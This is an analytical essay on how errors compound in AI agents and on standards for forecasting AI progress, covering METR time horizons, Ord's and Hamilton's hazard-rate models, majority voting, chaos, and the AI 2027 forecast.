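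LeCun did give Fridman a reason to expect errors to persist. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. This argument concerns unfamiliar questions and would apply equally to one-word answers, so compounding does not support it and it needs its own evidence.

### Independence, necessity and repair

The algebra is sound, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The dispute is about three premises: that errors occur independently at a constant rate, that every step is necessary, and that nothing repairs a mistake.

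Clustered errors cause far fewer task failures than independent errors at the same average rate. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten and errs on 9.1 percent of the steps in those tasks, but on only 0.1 percent of the steps in the others. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, yet it completes about 33 percent of 1,000-step tasks, because most of its errors fall in tasks it would have failed anyway. Nguyen and Fithian found that successes do cluster by task in METR's data.

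Many tasks also tolerate some mistakes. With a 1 percent error rate per step, a system makes ten errors in 1,000 steps on average, and it succeeds about 58 percent of the time if the task tolerates up to ten. LeCun's definition of e partly allows for this, since it includes only tokens that make a correct answer impossible. But e is then much smaller than the ordinary error rate, and nobody can measure it by counting a model's mistakes.

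Correcting errors matters most. The next table assumes a 1 percent error rate per step and a checker that catches and corrects a given share of errors.

| Errors caught | Error rate that remains | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% |

With this kind of checking, the chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. The system has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a checker, and the same chance of completing about 69,000 with the best checker in the table.

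Recovery can also change the form of the curve. Miranda describes a system that is either on or off track, with a chance e of going off track at each step and a chance r of returning. In the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, that fraction is 95 percent, and it stays there as long tasks get longer. This model is right when only the final state counts, as with a program that had many bugs during development but works when delivered. Miranda proposes testing which model better matches the success rates of real systems, but has not published results.

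The chance of recovery depends on whether the system can find its mistakes. A coding agent can run tests, and a system writing formal proofs can submit them to Lean, a program that checks each step. No comparable check exists for a research plan, so LeCun's formula may hold better for open-ended work than for code.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The builders of early computers had the same problem, because their components often failed. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed it in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. He treated error as an essential part of the machine's design, as important as its logic.

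His basic tool was the majority vote. Suppose three copies of a circuit compute the same signal and each is wrong with probability η. A gate then outputs whatever value at least two of them agree on. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate itself also fails with probability ε and gives the opposite value, so its output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

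If ε is 1 percent, the error settles at about 1.03 percent and stays there, however many rounds of voting follow. Without voting, errors would accumulate along a chain of such gates until the output was no better than a coin toss. Voting can hold the error down only if ε is below 1/6, because above that value each gate adds more error than the vote removes.

Two problems remain. Keeping the three copies independent means building everything before them three times, so the hardware triples with every layer. A single output wire is also never more reliable than the last gate. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a large bundle of wires, read the value from the whole bundle, and regularly cleaned it up by voting among randomly chosen wires. In lecture slides on his paper, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) say that enough redundancy can drive the chance of error towards zero. Von Neumann called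 his treatment unsatisfactory and hoped for a theory of error based on thermodynamics.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone could usually manage five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

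The team gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was not trained to reason at length. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. Several copies answered each question, and the first answer to lead by k votes won. If a copy is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

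1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, a lead of three votes picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. The chance of a perfect million-move solution is then about 99.9 percent. Without voting, that chance would be about one in 10⁴⁵⁵. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At the same accuracy, a lead of four votes is enough for a billion steps and a lead of five for a trillion. The extra votes can run in parallel.

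Voting fails if copies of the model make the same mistake, so clustered errors hurt a vote even though they help a single run. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Many of these shared errors came from answers that were unusually long or badly formatted. The error rate rose to about 10 percent once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens, so the team threw such answers away and asked the model again.

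The demonstration refutes the claim that autoregressive models must fail at very long tasks, but it covers a favourable case. The puzzle splits into small steps with exactly one right answer each, and it has a known strategy, which Meyerson and colleagues put in the prompt. They chose this setup to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can invent one. Most long projects come without a list of steps, and voting can't fix a bad plan that most of the voters favour.

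### Ord's half-life

For ordinary tasks, the best evidence on how errors accumulate is METR's record of which tasks each AI system completed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success at a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/T)

where T is its 50 percent time horizon, which works exactly like the half-life of a radioactive nucleus. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

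Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that AI agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error of the 15 minutes METR measured. Across six models, Ord judged by eye that his one-parameter curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curve.

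The model also implied that high reliability was a long way off. The 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, so at METR's original pace it would reach any given length about four years later. Ord later pointed out that METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Whatever the shape of the curve, this means that newer models had cut the hazard rate by about the same factor throughout.

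Human performance did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and at more than 20 percent of those lasting 12 hours. Ord wrote that the model would give 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but he halved the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. The correct figure is 0.4 percent, so people depart from the model much further than he thought.

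### Hamilton's second parameter

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by allowing it to vary. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how patients survive:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success at length t, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rate rises with t if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1.

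Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model and for people. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but he found no link between size and κ, although the estimates were rough. The human κ explains the results that puzzled Ord, because it gives a 22 percent success rate on tasks eight times as long as the 50 percent horizon.

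Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he notes that a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant rate, because the constant rate is a special case of it. But he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

His title overstates what the data show, however. METR records whether an agent succeeded at each task, not when it went wrong, so nobody has observed the hazard rate falling during a task. A mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon is then about 1.2 hours. On tasks four times that long, it succeeds 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if a single constant rate applied to every task. Ord himself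 raised this possibility in 2025. Hamilton likewise warns that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

### Three curves for the same data

METR's logistic curve is a third candidate. The table compares the three forms for agents with the same 50 percent horizon. The logistic has a slope of 1, which is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1 |
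|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

At four times the horizon, the constant rate clearly differs from the Weibull and the logistic, which agree with each other. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Barry predicted each model's results on task families left out of the fit, and the two again did about equally well.

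The three curves give different predictions at high reliability, which matters most for work that nobody will check. A model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes under the constant rate, 16 minutes under the logistic and 84 seconds under the Weibull. Ord, using Hamilton's fits, puts the gap between the logistic and the Weibull at a factor of 20. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would reach 27 hours after about two years under the constant rate or the logistic, and after about three under the Weibull.

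Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks easy enough that almost every attempt succeeds, far more than METR has. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible but concludes that nobody knows the 99 percent horizon. Under all three curves, the 99 percent horizon could still grow as fast as the 50 percent horizon, provided the curves keep the same shape.

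### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially instead of small failures adding up. If a forecaster's initial error is δ₀ and it doubles every d days, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, after

t = d × log₂(Δ/δ₀) days

Measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends a forecast by only 3.3 doubling times of the error, however accurate the measurements already were. The length of the forecast therefore grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy.

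In 2023 AI Impacts argued that this limits superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. However clever a system is, it can't measure the world perfectly, so some events will remain unpredictable to it. In pinball, for example, if every bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to the width of the ball in about 12 bounces.

Weather is the best-studied case. The common belief that forecasts can't reach beyond about two weeks goes back to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. Later work suggested that forecast range grows even more slowly than the logarithm of initial accuracy, because small-scale errors, such as a misplaced thunderstorm, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Each further halving of the initial error therefore adds less time than the one before. A 2019 study found that cutting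 today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly compared the forecast with the actual weather and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This lowered the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts showed some skill up to 33 days ahead and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

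Chaos still amplified the errors, with the squared error doubling every 5.8 days between day 2.5 and day 14, so the forecasts lasted longer because they started from better conditions, not because errors grew more slowly. Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find those conditions, and it is an open question whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. When they fed the improved conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's faults.

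The test also left out the process that is supposed to impose the two-week limit. The version of GraphCast they used divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same version, and its findings also apply only to large weather systems. The experiments show that large-scale weather may be more predictable than meteorologists thought, but they can't show that small-scale errors are harmless.

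The chaos argument about superintelligence is weakest where it infers limits on power from limits on prediction. Chaos limits detailed forecasts made from a single set of measurements, but a system that acts in the world can keep measuring and correcting its course, much as a checker repairs errors before they compound. Sensitivity to small changes can even make a system easier to steer. In the early 1980s, NASA redirected a satellite called ISEE-3 to a comet using very little fuel, because repeated passes of the Moon amplified small course changes.

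## Standards for using a curve in a forecast

Weather models have a good reputation because people checked millions of their forecasts against the weather that followed, as Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. Forecasts of AI progress are too few and too recent to check this way, so readers have to judge them mostly by how forecasters made them. The seven standards proposed here would help, and other fields already follow most of them.

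1. State the quantity, its unit and its link to the outcome that matters.
2. Fit rival forms by the same method and show them all.
3. Name the mechanism, and measure its parameters separately where possible.
4. Hindcast the method.
5. Give the range over which the form should hold.
6. Put uncertainty on the form as well as on the parameters.
7. Say in advance which observation would make you drop the form instead of adjusting it.

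### A checklist from epidemiology

The closest existing standard is EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist for research that forecasts epidemics. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee drafted 20 items and invited 69 specialists to score their importance from 1 to 10, of whom 46 took part. The committee kept items that averaged at least 8, dropped those below 5 and took the rest to a meeting in January 2020.

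The final list has 19 items. Among other things, forecasters should define the exact outcome, document their assumptions, compare their results with a simple benchmark, justify how far ahead they forecast and describe their method's weaknesses. They should also say whether they made the forecast before or after the events.

EPIFORGE covers what to report and gives no advice on how to forecast. The IHME could have followed every item in it in spring 2020 and still published its symmetrical curve of Covid deaths. But readers would have seen the assumption of symmetry written down and could have asked what justified it.

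Outsiders can also use the EPIFORGE checklist to grade published work. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* gave each study that mapped the risk from mosquito-borne viruses a score of up to 18 points, using nine criteria based on the checklist. A high score means that researchers described their work fully, but their forecast can still be wrong.

### The quantity and the outcome

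EPIFORGE's examples of a target are the number of new cases two weeks ahead and the week an outbreak peaks. An equally definite target for AI would be the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR reports for a public model by the end of 2027, whereas "AI will reach human level" is too vague to score.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, meaning that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall therefore lack a good vertical axis. If he is right, forecasters can still predict a score, but they have to argue separately that the score is evidence about the outcome.

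The checklist also distinguishes forecasts, which are claims about what will happen, from projections, which are claims about what would happen under stated conditions. The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios were projections in this sense.

### Rival forms, including a damped one

One rival deserves a place in every comparison because it has done well in forecasting competitions. A common method for business data takes the latest level of a series and its latest trend, and extends the trend in a straight line. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed shrinking the trend a little at each step. The forecast h steps ahead is then

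level + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here b is the latest change per step, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the line stays straight. If φ is 0.95, each step adds 5 percent less than the one before.

Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run competitions that test forecasting methods on data that the organisers hold back. In the third, published in 2000, forecasts that gradually flattened the trend, known as damped forecasts, were more accurate on average than straight-line ones across 3,003 series. Many trends weaken, and a straight line tends to overshoot when they do.

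The evidence for damped trends only partly carries over to AI. The data came mostly from business and economics, and the forecasts went at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. Forecasts of technology costs showed no detectable bias for up to 11 years without damping. Damping would also have made recent AI forecasts worse, because forecasts from the seven-month trend of March 2025 were already too low. So a damped trend is worth showing alongside other curves, but there is no good reason to make it the only one.

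The table projects forward 13 months from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. A damped trend here is one that flattens on a logarithmic chart, so the number of doublings per month falls.

| Form | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 330 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every seven months again | 98 hours |
| Damped trend, starting at the 3.6-month pace, with φ = 0.95 per month | 160 hours |
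| Logistic, early doubling time 3.6 months, ceiling of 2,000 hours | 290 hours |
| Accelerating, each doubling 10 percent quicker than the last | 510 hours |

All five forecasts start from the same measurement, and METR's data so far cannot rule out any of them. After only 13 months, the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest.

### Mechanisms, one link at a time

Fermi's team could forecast when its pile would become critical because it measured the multiplication factor on smaller stacks first. Nobody can make an equivalent measurement for AI research yet, but a forecaster can at least split the mechanism into parts and look for evidence on each.

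Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in AI research into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought, but he changed his view of the second only slightly. A doubling of pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips will hold AI research back, but the shortage could still matter later.

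Splitting the loop into links also limits what a sceptic can argue. Someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to conclude that each unit of effort now brings more progress, which strengthens the third link. The links still rest on Davidson's judgments rather than measurements, so the evidence for them is much weaker than what Fermi had.

### Hindcasts and simple models

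Forecasters who can't measure a mechanism can still check their method on old data. The main risk is adjusting the method until it passes. EPIFORGE therefore recommends that researchers report how many models they considered and whether they had already seen the test data.

Simple models have an advantage in forecasting. Saltelli and colleagues warn that adding detail usually improves the fit to past data but makes predictions worse. They give the extreme example of a model the US Department of Energy used to assess the risk of burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to cover a million years. But the time water takes to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, so the rest of the detail was irrelevant.

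### How far a form can be trusted

In *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the misuse of physics-style models in finance, the financial economist Andrew Lo and the physicist Mark Mueller show how hard it can be to tell when a curve's form has stopped holding. They simulate a weight on a spring whose period switches at random between 30 minutes and an hour, and imagine an observer who doesn't know about the switching.

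If the weight usually keeps one rhythm for hours, the observer can identify both. If it switches every few seconds, it moves almost exactly as if it were on a single spring with an in-between rhythm, and treating it that way works very well. When it switches about as often as it swings, the data give no clear sign of what is producing them. With random noise added, the two rhythms begin to emerge only with 50 times as much data.

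Forecasts of AI over the next few years are hard because the pace of progress may change within the forecast period. METR's trend ran at one pace for about five years and then sped up in 2024. Lo and Mueller advise extreme caution when the uncertainty and the decision have similar timescales. A forecast for the next three months is much safer, because the pace is less likely to change.

They also claim that when quantitative models in finance fail, it is almost always because people used methods meant for one level of uncertainty on another. They support this with worked examples, not a count of failures, so "almost always" is a guess.

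### Uncertainty about the form

Most published error bars cover only uncertainty in the parameters. In spring 2020, modellers told the British government to expect 510,000 Covid deaths if it did nothing. Their own check gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, but Saltelli and colleagues point out that it varied only one parameter.

Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations. Three of them did this for forecasts of how much farmland the world will irrigate, varying population growth, the spread of irrigation and the equation that links the two. The resulting estimates differed by more than a factor of five.

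More data will not by itself remove this kind of uncertainty. METR reported that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. This made the measurement of one model more precise, but it gave little evidence about whether horizons will follow an exponential or a logistic curve next year, because both curves pass through the same point.

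A forecaster can give each functional form a probability and combine the resulting forecasts. The probabilities will be subjective, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

### When to drop a form

Lo and Mueller invent a trading strategy that gains 2 percent on 55 percent of days and loses 2 percent on the others. It returns 65 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 53 percent. They say that losing half the money in the first year would be well within the normal range and that carrying on may be the right response, though the loss should also weaken the trader's confidence in the strategy.

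By their own figures, however, the loss is about 2.2 standard deviations below the average. On a bell curve, a loss at least that large has a chance of only about 1.5 percent. A trader who had calculated that beforehand and set a limit would have had a good reason to stop, while a trader without a limit could attribute any result to bad luck.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Matt Runchey makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts. He argues that METR commits to an exponential and a doubling time but names no observation that would make it abandon the exponential. The record supports him, since METR kept the exponential when the doubling time went from seven months to 3.6.

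As an alternative, Runchey offers Sornette's equation for bubbles, with the time horizon in place of the price. If we ignore its oscillations, the growth rate is mB(t_c − t)^(m−1), where t_c is the critical date and B and m are positive constants. If m is below 1, growth accelerates towards t_c. If m is 1, growth is exponential, as on METR's chart. If m is above 1, growth slows to a stop at t_c, although Runchey describes an m of 1.5 as compatible with rapid growth. A good estimate of m would show which of these three paths best fits the data.

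Runchey doesn't attempt the estimate, because the full equation has seven parameters and METR's series is too short. He does follow his own advice by promising to rule out an approaching critical date for this measure, in writing, if a competent person fits the equation within twelve months and finds m outside the range from 0 to 1 or no sign of the oscillations.

A date built into the equation is less of a safeguard than he suggests. Valentin2026's date of infinity depended on one parameter, so a forecaster whose first date had passed could have changed the parameter to get a later one. The date is a commitment only if the forecaster publishes the parameters with it and doesn't change them. EPIFORGE asks for time-stamped versions of each forecast, which serves this purpose.

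AI companies already state in advance some of the observations that would count as acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might be about to meet this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. The two sides still disagree, but they are now arguing about the same two things, how fast progress is and why.

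### Two forecasts against the list

METR publishes no forecast for 2027, so the first column of the table shows how well the common practice of extending METR's line to the end of that year meets the standards. The second column does the same for the accelerating curve in the original AI 2027 forecast of April 2025.

| Standard | METR's trend, extended to the end of 2027 | AI 2027's accelerating curve |
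|---|---|---|
| Quantity and link | Clear unit, weak link to real work | Clear unit, but the two forecasters' targets differ 80-fold |
| Rival forms | Usually one line; four shapes fit about equally well | Two forms shown, but no fair test between them |
| Mechanism | Several candidates, none measured well enough | Named, but not measured |
| Hindcast | The March 2025 trend was almost four times too low by November 2026 | Run backwards, part of the model contradicted a forecaster's own estimate |
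| Range | Needs tasks of about two working months | Ends at the target, with no limit based on evidence |
| Uncertainty | On the measurements, rarely on the form | On the form, but not on the 10 percent |
| Reason to drop it | None stated | None stated |

Extending METR's trend does best on the standard for units and worst on the last standard, though that shortfall is easy to fix. Doubling every 3.6 months would take the time horizon from 27 hours to about 270 hours by November 2027. Each measurement is usually uncertain by plus or minus about one doubling, so the change between two measurements is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings. Any result from about 100 to 720 hours would therefore fit the trend. A return to seven-month doubling would give about 90 hours, just below that range.

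If the result falls outside that range, the forecaster should stop assuming a constant rate. The doubling time has already needed one revision, and a second would suggest that the rate depends on something the chart doesn't show, such as spending or the amount of reinforcement learning. The test works only if METR keeps the same tasks and has enough very long ones.

AI 2027 handled uncertainty better than most forecasts in one respect, because it split most of its probability between two forms of curve. But, as titotal objected, it treated the 10 percent shrinkage as certain. Saltelli and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a model that guides British transport policy and depends on a guess about how many people will share each car three decades from now.

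The link to real work is also weak. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, the original scenario's task lengths are 111 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 114 times those Google measured.

Doubling times are the fairest test of the accelerating curve, because errors in the level of the horizons barely affect them. Without any extra speed-up from AI research, the curve implies an average doubling time of about 3.2 months over the year to November 2026, close to the 3.6 months METR measured. It implies an average of about 1.9 months over the following year. If the doubling time is still above three months in November 2027, forecasters should reject the curve rather than refit it with a different percentage.

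The scenario's critics need to meet the same standards. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave each of eight conditions in the scenario a 5 percent chance, which multiply to about four in 100 billion. Like LeCun's formula for errors, this assumes that the conditions are independent, but rapid progress in AI research would make several of them more likely at once. If the first has a 5 percent chance and each of the others has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.14 percent, roughly 36 million times higher.

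### Objections

Most of these standards can be met in a sentence each, so they leave room for useful rough forecasts, though some forecasters will disagree. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was a quick personal guess, but it gave a measurement, a date, a median and two 20 percent tails. Anyone could therefore compare it with the outcome, even though the change of tasks complicated the scoring. A checklist can still be followed without thought, and a neat table of rival fits may make a forecast look more trustworthy than it is.

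Hindcasts and rival fits take work, and someone who has to give a view in a meeting can't produce them. EPIFORGE asks researchers to publish their data and code or explain why they can't. A forecaster could likewise write "I have not hindcast this", and readers would know to widen the range. Pollett and colleagues add that admitting a weakness does not make a forecast worthless.

Forecasters who don't know the mechanism behind a trend still have to make forecasts, and the record of technology costs shows that a trend can be worth extending without one. By default, they can expect the trend to last as long again as it already has. But not knowing the mechanism is a reason to look less far ahead, allow for more forms of curve, and limit what depends on the forecast. When a model leaves its domain of validity, Lo and Mueller think it is sensible either to build a better model or to admit ignorance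 and limit the damage it can do, which in trading means capping the size of each bet. A government that planned its AI policy around one date could similarly keep some measures that would still make sense if the date were wrong by three years in either direction.

The hardest objection to answer is that refusing to extrapolate is itself a forecast. Someone who changes no plans because they distrust every curve is assuming that AI will stay as it is. In March 2025, that assumption gave a time horizon of one hour for November 2026. The actual horizon was 27 times as long, but less than four times as long as the seven-month doubling trend predicted. The crude extrapolation was wrong, but planning on it would have been much better than planning on no change.

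Declining to give a number is sometimes right. Saltelli and colleagues praise Anthony Fauci, the American epidemic adviser, for telling a politician that there was "no number-answer to your question". But someone who declines to give a date for a future AI system can still say what they are preparing for. If their plans would work only if progress is slow, they are relying on a curve too, and they should be as ready as other forecasters to say what would change their minds.
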